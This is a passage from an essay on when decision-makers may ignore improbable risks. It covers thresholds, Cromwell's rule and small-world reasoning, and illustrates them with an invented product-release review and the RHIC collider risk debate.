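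People could instead delete improbable *circumstances*, such as the two middle columns of the table. A and B would then tie, and the deleted columns would break the tie in favour of B. But Kosonen shows that people's preferences can form a cycle if they work out the circumstances separately for each pair of options. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%. Ticket A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Ticket B always pays $10. Ticket C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

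Someone comparing A with B has to count "1 or 2", which has a probability of exactly 2%, and prefers A. When comparing B with C, they set aside 1 and prefer B. A and C pay differently on 2, so comparing them requires treating 1 and 2 separately. Each has a probability of only 1%, so the person sets aside both and prefers C. The same person therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful method, which they call *tail discounting*. Someone using it ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the worst, so long as the probability of doing that badly or worse stays within the threshold. The person sets aside the best outcomes in the same way, and uses those set aside at either end only to break ties. This solves the problem of division, because disasters of similar size count together, and it keeps the person from choosing an option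 that can only turn out worse.

The method has a serious drawback, though, because the size of a disaster hardly matters when its probability is just below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year, with a probability very close to the threshold. Someone using tail discounting would have to say that this is no worse than a very slightly more probable prospect of one person suffering for an hour. That is a bad feature in a method for safety reviews, which aim to avoid the worst outcomes.

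Kosonen thinks the hardest problem for every version may be the *money pump*, a series of choices that leaves a person with a sure loss. People who use thresholds are vulnerable because they can value a gamble differently once part of it has been settled. Suppose harm occurs only if a sensor breaks (a probability of 1 in 100) and the controller then trusts it (1 in 200). The combined probability is 0.005%, so a manager who follows Buffon won't pay even 0.01 for a repair before the release. If a sensor then breaks, the probability of harm rises to 0.5%, and the manager will pay up to 5 for the same repair. The manager could have predicted this change of mind. Ignoring small probabilities can therefore make someone's earlier and later choices conflict, although this example isn't a full money pump because most sensors never break.

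Having no threshold also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives him ten years with a probability of 99.9%. The man accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile, since it multiplies the reward by ten for a tiny extra risk. After 50,000 exchanges, the man dies holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

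To avoid this result, the man must either refuse one of the exchanges or deny that a series of tickets, each better than the one before, must end with one better than the first. Under Buffon's threshold, he would refuse the 9,206th exchange, which would lower his chance of living to just below 1 in 10,000. But he would have accepted the first 9,205, so he would still almost certainly die. Beckstead and Thomas say that no threshold seems to rule out all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

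Another solution is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. The mugger then can't keep raising the stakes, and nobody has to ignore small probabilities. According to Kosonen, standard decision theory already implies such a limit. But the limit causes problems when outcomes are close to it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year under the first gamble and 10⁸⁰ under the second. If it lands tails, one person has one enjoyable day under the first and two under the second. If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people is already almost as bad as anything can be, the extra day could make the second gamble better. That is hard to accept, but the release example is far from such cases because its worst loss is 1,000 units.

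### Forty small risks

A review normally has to consider more than one fault. Suppose the engineers list forty failure scenarios, each with a probability of 0.005% and a cost of 1,000 units. Any one of them alone would reduce the value of releasing only from 1 to 0.95, which is too little to justify a test that cost 0.1. The chair could therefore dismiss every scenario in turn, each time with apparently good reason. But if at most one scenario can be real, their combined probability is 0.2%. Releasing is then worth 1 − 1,001 × 0.002, or about −1.00, so the company should wait.

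The expected-value test must therefore apply to everything the chair leaves out, taken together. If there were only nineteen scenarios, the chair could leave them all out and still be right to release the controller. A twentieth would bring the total probability to 0.1% and make waiting very slightly better. Grouping also affects which tests are worth running. Testing for one scenario saves only 0.05 on average, but a perfect test for all forty would make the whole plan worth about 0.90, after subtracting 0.1 for the test itself.

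Adding the probabilities gives the highest possible combined probability. If all forty scenarios result from the same faulty chip, they may be all real or all unreal, and the combined probability may be as low as 0.005%. If they are independent, it is very close to 0.2%. The chair therefore needs to ask how probable each scenario is and whether the scenarios have common causes.

Lewis partly anticipated the problem. His Rule of Belief applies only if the degree of belief is "high not just because the possibility in question is unspecific". "Something on the list goes wrong" is more probable than any single item because it covers more, so Lewis would not treat its higher probability as a reason against ignoring it. This may be reasonable for deciding what people know, but it doesn't help the company, which loses 1,000 units whichever item turns out to be real.

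Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that people who use a threshold will either ignore risks they should not, including the certain death of a person, or lack the information to apply it. Suppose a bullet fired into a crowd of 20,000 people is sure to kill exactly one of them, and everyone is equally likely to be hit. Each person's risk is 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who considered the risks one person at a time would ignore them all, even though one person is certain to die.

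The natural repair is to add up the risks before applying the threshold, but the chair then needs a list of everything that could go wrong, with a probability for each item and some idea of how the items overlap. Few people have that much information, so the second half of the dilemma is serious. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren reply to Aven and Seif, who defend ignoring trivial risks as useful in practice. That defence is fair if it means that people have to stop listing risks somewhere, but it doesn't show that the risks left off the list add up to a small risk.

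To fix this, Martin Smith replaces probability with another measure, *normic risk*. Roughly, an outcome has a low normic risk if only a very abnormal course of events would bring it about. If forty outcomes are equally abnormal, it is just as abnormal for at least one of them to happen, so normic risks don't accumulate as probabilities do. Some critics object that risks do add up, and Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, argues that reinterpreting his theory can avoid the objection to some extent. The critics seem to be right in the release example, because the company would lose about 2 units on average from the forty scenarios, however abnormal each was.

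Small chances can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid approaching the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed, but if every operator ignores their own tiny chance, nobody fires. The operators could instead consider whether their combined chance is good, but then what each should do would depend on how many others faced the same choice, even if they were far away and could not affect one another.

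The same question arises when one person makes a series of choices. Kosonen reports that Yoaav Isaacs raised this problem for thresholds, and that Nicholas Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. They would then need to say which choices are similar enough. Expected value doesn't require this. Suppose a company makes forty separate releases, each with one scenario at 0.005%. The combined probability of at least one failure is again about 0.2%, but the company now gains 1 unit from each success. The forty releases are together worth about 38 units, provided that one failure doesn't affect the others. A single release with forty scenarios is a bad bet because it carries all the risks for only one gain.

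### How stakes move the bar

Lewis mentions in a footnote that he could have added a separate Rule of High Stakes instead of letting the Rule of Belief depend on the stakes. He doesn't say how much the stakes matter in either version, but the break-even formula gives an amount. When the loss is much larger than the gain, multiplying the loss by ten divides the break-even probability by about ten.

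Gardiner adds a third bank customer, Middy, whose stakes fall between Loren's and Hiram's. She will owe an $80 overdraft fee if her pay doesn't reach her account by Saturday evening. She has the same evidence as the other two. Gardiner thinks this evidence is enough for Loren, but that Middy should also consider whether the bank has since cut its hours or whether she has misremembered the day. She can check both by reading the sign as she drives past. The sign could be out of date, but plausibly she may disregard that possibility. Hiram, who might be evicted, has to consider more remote possibilities before relying on the bank being open.

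Some invented figures show how this fits the expected-value test. Suppose each customer loses $5 worth of time by queueing on Friday. If the bank is closed on Saturday, Loren loses $2 worth of time on a wasted trip, Middy pays her $80, and Hiram loses the equivalent of $5,000. Suppose also that the probability of finding the bank closed is 3% for someone relying on memory and 0.2% for someone who has read the sign saying it opens on Saturdays.

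| Customer | Queue if the probability exceeds | Relying on memory (3%) | After reading the sign (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loren | Never | Drive on | Drive on |
| Middy | 6.25% | Drive on | Drive on |
| Hiram | 0.1% | Queue | Queue |

Loren can leave the possibility out completely, because she would do better to drive on even if she knew the bank would be closed. Middy shouldn't queue because of a 3% chance, but she should read the sign. If it says the bank is closed on Saturdays, she can join the queue and lose $5 instead of $80, so reading it is worth about $2 to her. The chair was in a similar position when the probability of a fault was 0.05%, which was too low to stop the release but high enough to justify a test. Hiram should queue even after reading the sign, unless he can find stronger evidence.

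The stakes here are what a person would lose by relying on a false belief, which may have little to do with how terrible the subject is. Gardiner gives the example of someone making a trivial decision that depends on whether a tidal wave has hit a distant town. The tidal wave would be a disaster for the town, but it matters very little whether this person is right about it. The digits in a passport number are unimportant in themselves, but it is important to copy them correctly onto a visa form. The chair should therefore ask what the company or its customers would lose by releasing the controller if the fault is real, rather than how frightening the fault sounds.

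Gardiner also observes that some cautious people check remote possibilities even when little is at stake, and some reckless people ignore ordinary ones even when a lot is at stake. Both fail to adjust to the stakes, as would someone who applied Buffon's threshold to every decision.

Philosophers disagree about whether stakes also affect what people know. *Purists*, as Gardiner calls them, hold that whether a true belief is knowledge depends only on things like evidence and competence. *Impurists* hold that it also depends on practical matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong. The usual argument for impurism starts from the link between knowledge and action, for which Gardiner cites Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, and Jason Stanley, among others. Suppose people may act on a claim if and only if they know it. Then Loren knows that the bank will be open and Hiram doesn't, even though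 they have the same evidence and are both right.

Purists can reject the link, but then Hiram knows that the bank will be open and should queue anyway, which sounds odd. Impurists must also accept an odd result. If Hiram's landlord rings to give him another two weeks, Hiram may come to know when the bank opens, although the landlord has told him nothing about the bank.

The chair doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that Hiram needs better evidence than Loren before he drives on. They also agree that one organisation's assurance may not be enough for another with more at stake. A toy manufacturer may have enough evidence to rely on a sensor whose failure would stop a toy train. If it tells the chair "we know this sensor is reliable", the chair still has to ask whether the evidence is good enough for a machine whose failure would cost 1,000 times as much.

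## How to leave a possibility out without treating it as impossible

Suppose the engineers estimate the probability of a sensor fault at one in a million, and the chair decides, on good grounds, to leave the fault out of Monday's decision. The chair could record the probability as zero, or keep the estimate on file without using it. Monday's decision is the same either way. The choice of method matters only if evidence for the fault turns up later.

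### Why a zero never moves

Suppose a customer then sends in a log that is 10,000 times more likely if the fault is real than if it is not. The odds on the fault were 1 to 999,999. Multiplying them by 10,000 brings the probability to about 1%, ten times the break-even figure in the release example. If the decision-maker had started with a probability of zero, the same log would have left it at zero.

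| Probability beforehand | After one such log | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 99% |

The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought it unreasonable to hold out against all possible evidence, so he proposed that nobody should give a probability of zero to anything that logic doesn't exclude. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Logical questions are exempt because a calculation can settle them completely. For example, most people should give a probability of 0.1 to the millionth digit of π being 7, but after working it out reliably they may give 0 or 1.

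People can also give a possibility zero probability without noticing. Lindley imagines a scientist who models a string of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one, because the model excluded a biased coin. Engineers do the same if their model treats the two sensors' failures as independent. They have then given a common cause zero probability, and no number of joint failures will lead them to infer one while they keep the model.

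Lindley also points out that two people can settle a disagreement by experiment only if neither began by ruling out the other's view. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, adds that a finite amount of evidence multiplies the odds by a finite amount. Someone who starts with any doubt therefore cannot become certain through observation.

One objection to Cromwell's rule is that the standard way of updating sets a possibility's probability to zero when the evidence contradicts it. A strict follower of the rule has to reply that the evidence is uncertain too, since somebody may have misread the log. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out how to update on uncertain evidence, but his method takes more effort.

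A more technical objection concerns quantities that vary continuously, such as the time a sensor takes to start. Each exact time has a probability of zero, although one of them will occur. O'Neill (2022), in *An Exposition of Possibility and Probability*, concludes that "possible" cannot mean "having a positive probability". Lindley had allowed for such cases by requiring only that no *range* of values has a probability of zero, which is enough for engineers because they never measure a time exactly.

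A decision-maker who wants to ignore probabilities below some threshold can do so when making a decision, without changing the probabilities themselves. For example, Buffon's man of 56 can ignore his chance of dying today and still use the same figure when deciding whether to make a will. This addresses the objection most likely to worry a decision-maker, which is that the rule leaves them vulnerable to Pascal's mugger.

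Cromwell's rule is also easy to satisfy. An engineer who gives the sensor fault a probability of one in a trillion trillion has followed it, even though no evidence the company could collect would raise that probability enough to matter.

### Enough probability to win

Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, proposed a stronger requirement in his essay "Scientific Inference" (1970). He restates it in *Vindication*, a later reply to a critic, as the requirement that a seriously proposed hypothesis get a prior probability high enough to give it a chance of being accepted by the end of an investigation. He called this the *tempering condition* and credited the idea to the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys.

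The starting probability a fault needs depends on how strong the evidence could be and how far the evidence has to raise that probability. Suppose the best evidence the company could collect would favour the fault by 10,000 to 1. To reach 50%, the fault must start at about 1 in 10,000. But the chair doesn't need to believe in the fault before stopping the release. Its probability only has to reach the break-even figure of 0.1%, so it can start at about 1 in 10 million. A fault therefore needs a much lower starting probability to get a fair hearing in a safety review than a theory needs in science.

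Paul Teller complained that Shimony had not explained what "seriously proposed" means. Shimony had seen that any precise definition would be arbitrary, and that without one too much would depend on personal judgment. He answered that a proposal is serious if somebody makes it in circumstances that have led to good hypotheses in the past. Shimony preferred to read this broadly, so that anyone's proposal counts if the way they arrived at it meets the standards of successful institutions. A narrower reading would admit only people with credentials from those institutions.

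The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon is less welcoming in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*. He thinks that hypotheses from scientific cranks have a negligible chance of being right, and that people may reasonably wonder about a competent scientist who strays into another field. But one of his own examples shows how experts can misjudge which hypotheses are serious. Alessandro Volta's invention of the battery in 1800 gave scientists a steady electric current. Nobody discovered that a current moves a compass needle until Hans Christian Oersted did in 1820. According to Salmon, other scientists' metaphysical commitments had apparently kept them from trying the experiment, while Oersted's rather different ones led him to try it. A committee of well-qualified physicists in 1810 might have thought the idea frivolous.

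In a release review, the person whose schedule a fault would upset should not be the only judge of whether it is serious. The chair can also be generous about which faults to list. At 1 in 10 million each, it would take almost 10,000 listed faults to bring their combined probability up to the break-even point, and listing a fault doesn't commit anyone to spending money on investigating it.

### Small worlds

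Even a generous chair cannot reason about every possibility on the list. Leonard Savage, who laid much of the groundwork for modern decision theory, wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that taking the proverb "look before you leap" to its limit would mean choosing a single plan for the rest of one's life that covered every contingency. He remarked that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead reason about a *small world*, a simplified description that ignores most distinctions.

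Ignoring a distinction in this way does not give anything a probability of zero. "The controller works" covers many detailed situations, including some with a power cut or a customer who pays late, and the value of 1 unit for a successful release should be an average over all of them. A small world goes wrong when that average is wrong or hides a difference between the options.

Lindley shows why the simplification is often safe. If people reason as though an event of small probability ε will not happen, the probability they give to anything else is off by at most about ε. (He allows 2ε, but ε is enough because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.) The chair can't rely on this limit for losses, because it applies only to probabilities. Leaving out faults with a combined probability of 0.2% shifts every other probability by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but in the release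 example it turns an expected loss of about 1 unit into an apparent gain of 1. The limit also holds only while the omitted event stays improbable, and the data can make that event more probable.

Leaving out something that has already happened is riskier. Lindley notes that a scientist who ignores a colleague's paper assumes, often without realising it, that the paper makes no difference to the question. A team that leaves an odd log entry out of its analysis makes the same assumption about the entry.

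In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (2013) gives an example in which a little more detail reverses the choice. He is at an airport, wondering whether to hire an Alfa or an economy car. There is a 40% chance that his department will pay. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 3.4. The economy car is worth 2, so he should hire the Alfa. Then he considers how his head of department will react. This lowers the Alfa's two values to 8 and −4 and its expected value to 0.8, so he should take the economy car.

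On Loui's reading, Savage avoided such reversals by supposing that an ideal small world implicitly allows for everything it leaves out. Loui thinks reversals are unavoidable. Roughly speaking, the philosopher James Joyce treats a preference in a small world as an estimate of what the person would prefer if the description were complete, and thinks the person should act on it only if it is their best estimate (*The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, 1999). By that standard, the first analysis of the Alfa was poor if Loui could have foreseen that his head of department would mind. An omitted possibility comes back into consideration when somebody has reason to expect that including it would change the ranking of the options, and the chair can ask the meeting directly whether anyone does.

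### Taking something for granted for a while

In "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992), Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from taking it for granted in a particular piece of reasoning, which he calls *acceptance*. He imagines owning a ladder and a dining chair, with equally good evidence and equal confidence that each is sound. He would sit on the chair without a thought, but he would not take the ladder's soundness for granted before climbing it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse.

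A decision-maker may accept a claim for one purpose and not for another, though how strongly they believe it should not depend on the purpose. An engineer planning next week's deliveries may assume that the controllers work, but should drop that assumption when writing the emergency instructions and again consider that the controllers might fail. Problems arise when somebody copies "the controllers work" from the delivery plan into a safety report and nobody remembers that it was an assumption.

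Bratman's engineer can decide what to accept, but people rarely have time to decide this for everything they rely on. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, in "Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment" (2014), describe belief as partly an automatic habit of treating a claim as true. The habit is defeasible, meaning that it stops when the person notices that relying on the claim could have bad consequences. A cook who believes that a soup contains no nuts will eat it without checking the label, but will check before serving it to a guest with a nut allergy. This is efficient if the person notices the risk, but the habit will continue if the only sign of trouble is in a log that nobody opens.

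Roger Clarke, in "Belief Is Credence One (in Context)" (2013), and Daniel Greco, in "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1" (2015), hold that to believe something is to be certain of it, but only relative to a context. In each context, people divide their confidence among the possibilities they take seriously there and give the rest zero probability. These zeros seem at first to defy Cromwell's rule, but they aren't permanent, because no evidence is needed to reverse them. When the context changes, the person starts using a larger set of possibilities, and the sensor fault has a positive probability again. Levi's engineer also has to enlarge her set of possibilities before she can test a rival view, but Levi requires a justification for enlarging it. On either account, the chair needs some way of knowing when to enlarge the set.

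In "How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?" (2019), Julia Staffel argues that ignoring a possibility would save people no effort if they had to recalculate all their probabilities whenever they started or stopped ignoring something. They must therefore use rougher shortcuts, she argues, and these can leave their attitudes inconsistent. For example, a company might assume there is no sensor fault when it decides how many repair staff to hire, then start taking the fault seriously a month later without revisiting the staffing. A decision-maker who brings a possibility back therefore needs to find the conclusions that depended on leaving it out.

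### A telephone call to Howard Raiffa

Loui imagines calling Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, from the airport to ask for help with the hire car. Raiffa asks for all the relevant distinctions, all the effects and all the available courses of action. Loui says he doesn't have time, so Raiffa tells him to keep to the important ones. Loui asks how important they have to be.

Raiffa could suggest modelling how much worse the decision would be, on average, without each consideration, or starting with whatever comes to mind and improving the analysis later. Loui says that followers of the Bayesian tradition want to believe that only the first answer is legitimate, but Loui thinks the second makes more sense.

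The first answer leads to a regress. To work out whether he can omit his head of department's reaction, Loui needs a model of how much that reaction matters. This second model will also leave things out, such as whether anyone will tell the head of department about the car. He then needs a third model to decide whether that omission is acceptable, and so on. Deciding when to stop thinking raises the same difficulty, which Loui calls Hamlet's problem, because more thought might always improve the decision, and so might more thought about whether to think more.

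Loui stops the regress by not requiring a perfect decision at the top. At some level, he writes, "one has to take one's chances." He treats each analysis as an argument for an action, which a better-informed argument can defeat. The analysis that included the head of department defeats the one that didn't, because it covers everything in the earlier one and more. On this view, an omitted possibility comes back into consideration when somebody includes it in a fuller argument, and the decision-maker acts on whichever argument is undefeated when time runs out.

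This is a fair description of how sensible people make decisions in a hurry, but it lets the decision depend heavily on when deliberation stops. A chair who wants to release could end the meeting while the argument for release was ahead. Loui suggests a partial remedy, which is to choose between good and bad deliberation strategies in advance, apart from any particular decision. Between reviews, a company could decide how long they should last, who must attend and which past failures to go through. The regress is also shorter than it looks whenever a rough upper limit on the probability is enough to decide.

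### When a new possibility comes to mind

A possibility that nobody had considered raises a different problem, because there is no earlier estimate to return to. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count people as unaware of a possibility if they could not include it in the decision without further evidence or reflection. This covers early industrialists who had no idea of a global greenhouse effect and someone who is merely absent-minded.

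The best-known proposal for such cases is *Reverse Bayesianism*, from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. When people become aware of a new possibility, they should give it some probability without changing the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that a software bug caused some stoppages and a 20% chance that a worn sensor did. Then someone suggests that customers have been pressing the stop button by accident, and the engineers give this 10%. The other two explanations fall to 72% and 18%, so the bug is still four times as probable as the worn sensor.

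That seems right for accidental button-pressing, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails in general. They imagine someone seeing their partner enter their best friend's house, on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and becoming convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now looks less probable *relative to* an ordinary friendship, because the party explains how friends could have behaved so suspiciously.

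The same could happen with the stoppages. Suppose they all came just after a restart, and the engineers favoured a software bug because they couldn't see how wear would produce that pattern. A colleague then points out that a worn sensor may be slow to start. Wear now explains the timing as well as the bug does, so the engineers should move their probabilities for the two closer together. An engineer who adds a new item to a risk register should therefore reread the old items, because some of their estimates may have depended on nobody having thought of the new one.

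The new possibility must also get its probability from somewhere. Shimony wanted scientists to reserve some in advance for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that nobody has yet thought of the right answer. Salmon reports that Shimony thought it should get a fairly high prior and existing theories fairly low ones, because the successful theory has so often been one that nobody had conceived at the time. But the catch-all is awkward to update, because people must say how likely the evidence would be if some unknown hypothesis were true. Salmon looks for a way to choose between known theories without that number. This doesn't help the chair much, because the chair wants to know whether anything will go wrong, not which of two faults is more likely.

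Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp "every other way the world might be" well enough to give it a probability. They accept a more modest catch-all, for whatever a person suspects they may have missed. They give the example of releasing a foreign moth in Australia in the 1920s to eat an invasive cactus, a decision that needed such a catch-all. The moth controlled the cactus, but some other animals that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly. A conservationist who knows that history can expect surprises from the next introduced species without knowing what they will be.

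A company can look at its own history in the same way, but it will seldom have released enough products. If it has released sixty and none has failed seriously from an unlisted cause, the rate of such failures could still, by the rule of three, be as high as about 5%, fifty times the break-even probability. More lists won't close that gap, but precautions that work whatever the cause, such as an emergency stop or a small first release, would reduce the loss.

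### Keeping a record of what was left out

People forget why they left something out, and they leave the company. A record should let a stranger see what the decision assumed and when to stop assuming it. For a version of the sensor fault that even the most worried engineer puts at no more than 0.005%, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Ground | Probability at most 0.005%, so no precaution can save more than 0.05 on average, and the cheapest costs 0.1 |
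| Scope | The decision to release version 2 to factories on Monday; the staffing plan also relies on it |
| Owner | The engineer who receives customers' logs and can halt deliveries |
| What reopens it | A log of sensors disagreeing after a restart; a new sensor supplier; a combined probability of 0.1% for everything left out |

The stated ground should identify which kind of reason the chair had. "Too improbable to matter", "makes no difference to the comparison" and "we ran out of time" require different follow-up, and a reader who sees only "not considered credible" can't tell which applied. Stating the scope prevents the assumption from being carried into other documents, as it was from the delivery plan into the safety report. The scope should also list the other conclusions that depend on the omission, since somebody will have to revise them if the fault comes back.

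The owner needs to be a particular person who will see the evidence and has the authority to act on it. When the owner changes jobs, someone else has to take over the entry.

The event that reopens the question should be something a person can observe, because "if new information emerges" is too vague to prompt anyone. Lindley's work suggests a further test. Every set of data has something odd about it, so an odd log should reopen the question only when the omitted fault would explain it. If a string of digits that should be random has a one in every odd place and a zero in every even place, a scientist will look for a mechanism that alternates. A string with ones exactly in the prime-numbered places is just as improbable, but no plausible mechanism would produce it, and Lindley thinks the scientist can only conclude that something unusual happened.

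Keeping a number on file also lets the company work out beforehand how much evidence would justify halting deliveries. A fault with a probability of 0.005% reaches the break-even point with evidence that favours it by about 20 to 1, assuming that halting deliveries costs as much as waiting would have. Two independent logs that each favour the fault by 5 to 1 together favour it by 25 to 1, so an owner who dismisses each log separately as too weak will fail to act even though the combined evidence is strong enough.

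## Three decisions outside AI: a particle collider, a waste repository and a nuclear plant's sea defences

The release review is an invented example with invented probabilities. In real decisions, people have to find the probabilities or do without them. In each of the three cases below, people set aside the possibility of a disaster that nobody had seen happen. Physicists argued that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. American regulators required the planners of a nuclear waste repository to ignore events below a set probability. A Japanese power company sent a tsunami estimate for further study and kept its reactors running.

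### A collider and the end of the world

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people worried that it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), he seems to have started a second scare by bringing up *strangelets*. These are hypothetical lumps of strange matter, which contains a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert the nuclei it met into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries after his comments. Brookhaven asked four physicists,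 including Wilczek, to review the danger.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a strangelet, a very small lump of strange matter, could be dangerous only if four things were true: strange matter was stable in bulk, strangelets lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make one, and it had a negative electric charge, because a positive one would repel atomic nuclei. Theory counted against all four, and even suggested that RHIC was less likely to make strangelets than lower-energy machines already running. The physicists concluded that established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and they saw no reason to delay.

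They also appealed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. Iron nuclei with at least the energy of those older machines strike iron on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second. That is roughly 10²⁸ collisions over the Moon's life, and none has turned it into strange matter. RHIC would produce far fewer, about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The physicists used a similar count to address the fear that a collision might tip empty space into a different state, destroying everything as the change spread at the speed of light. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now, so they put the chance of RHIC causing such a change at no more than about 2 in 10³⁶.

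The Moon's survival is reassuring only if dangerous strangelets made by cosmic rays would have destroyed it. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon sends the collision products forward at high speed, and a fast strangelet might break up before it did any damage. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the clouds that form stars and eventually make the stars explode. Astronomers see few such explosions, which limits how often collisions can produce dangerous strangelets. But this argument fails if a strangelet lasts long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decays before it reaches a star.

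Jaffe and colleagues replied that setting this evidence aside does not make a disaster any more likely. That is correct, but without the evidence, the case for safety rests on theory alone.

### How small is small enough

The first version of the review described some of its upper limits on the risk, including one of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) pointed out that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a figure like that for the destruction of the Earth.

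Dar and his colleagues had a much lower limit on the risk, 1 in 50 million over ten years. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and a gamble with the same average loss is at least as bad. De Rujula, who led a panel for the European laboratory CERN, called this multiplication "absurd". But he and his colleagues had made an elementary mistake when they wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried the full 1 in 50 million risk, the chance that one of them destroyed the planet would be about 63%.

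Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk could be zero, just as a drug given to 300 patients without an incident could be harmless. He objected that people had presented the limits as sufficient on their own. For comparison, he used a British rule for nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of an accident that would kill about five people should be no more than one in a million. Scaling that limit to an accident that would kill everyone gives about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations would make it far smaller.

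After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring remarks. In the revised version, they say that they do not attempt to decide what risk would be acceptable and that they rely on the physics. Kent accepted this as a scientific correction, but as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version. He was not aware that Brookhaven had sought approval again.

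Some people objected that Kent counted the harm of a catastrophe but left out the benefits of the research. He agreed that this was partly fair. But appealing to the benefits means arguing that the risk is worth taking, whereas Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible. Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to consult experts with no stake in it. Brookhaven had a stake because a delay at RHIC could have helped its competitors at CERN.

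Kent's criticism seems right, but he deliberately left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough without the limits. The answer depends on how far to trust an argument that looks sound.

### When the argument may be wrong

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion has assumed that the calculation is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to drop that assumption. The argument is either sound or flawed, and the disaster could happen in either case. The probability that the argument is sound *and* the disaster happens is the chance of soundness multiplied by the risk if it is sound. The same goes for the other case. Adding the two gives the total:

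total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose the claimed risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but the argument for that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

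| Claimed risk | Total risk, with the same chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | Just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

Once a claimed probability is below about one in a million, lowering it further makes almost no difference. This is a problem for statements like one by the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that in a talk he mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster.

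A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. The argument about exploding stars needed around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

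Mistakes can occur in the calculation, in the model or in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of an American nuclear bomb left one reaction out of their model, and in a 1954 test the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

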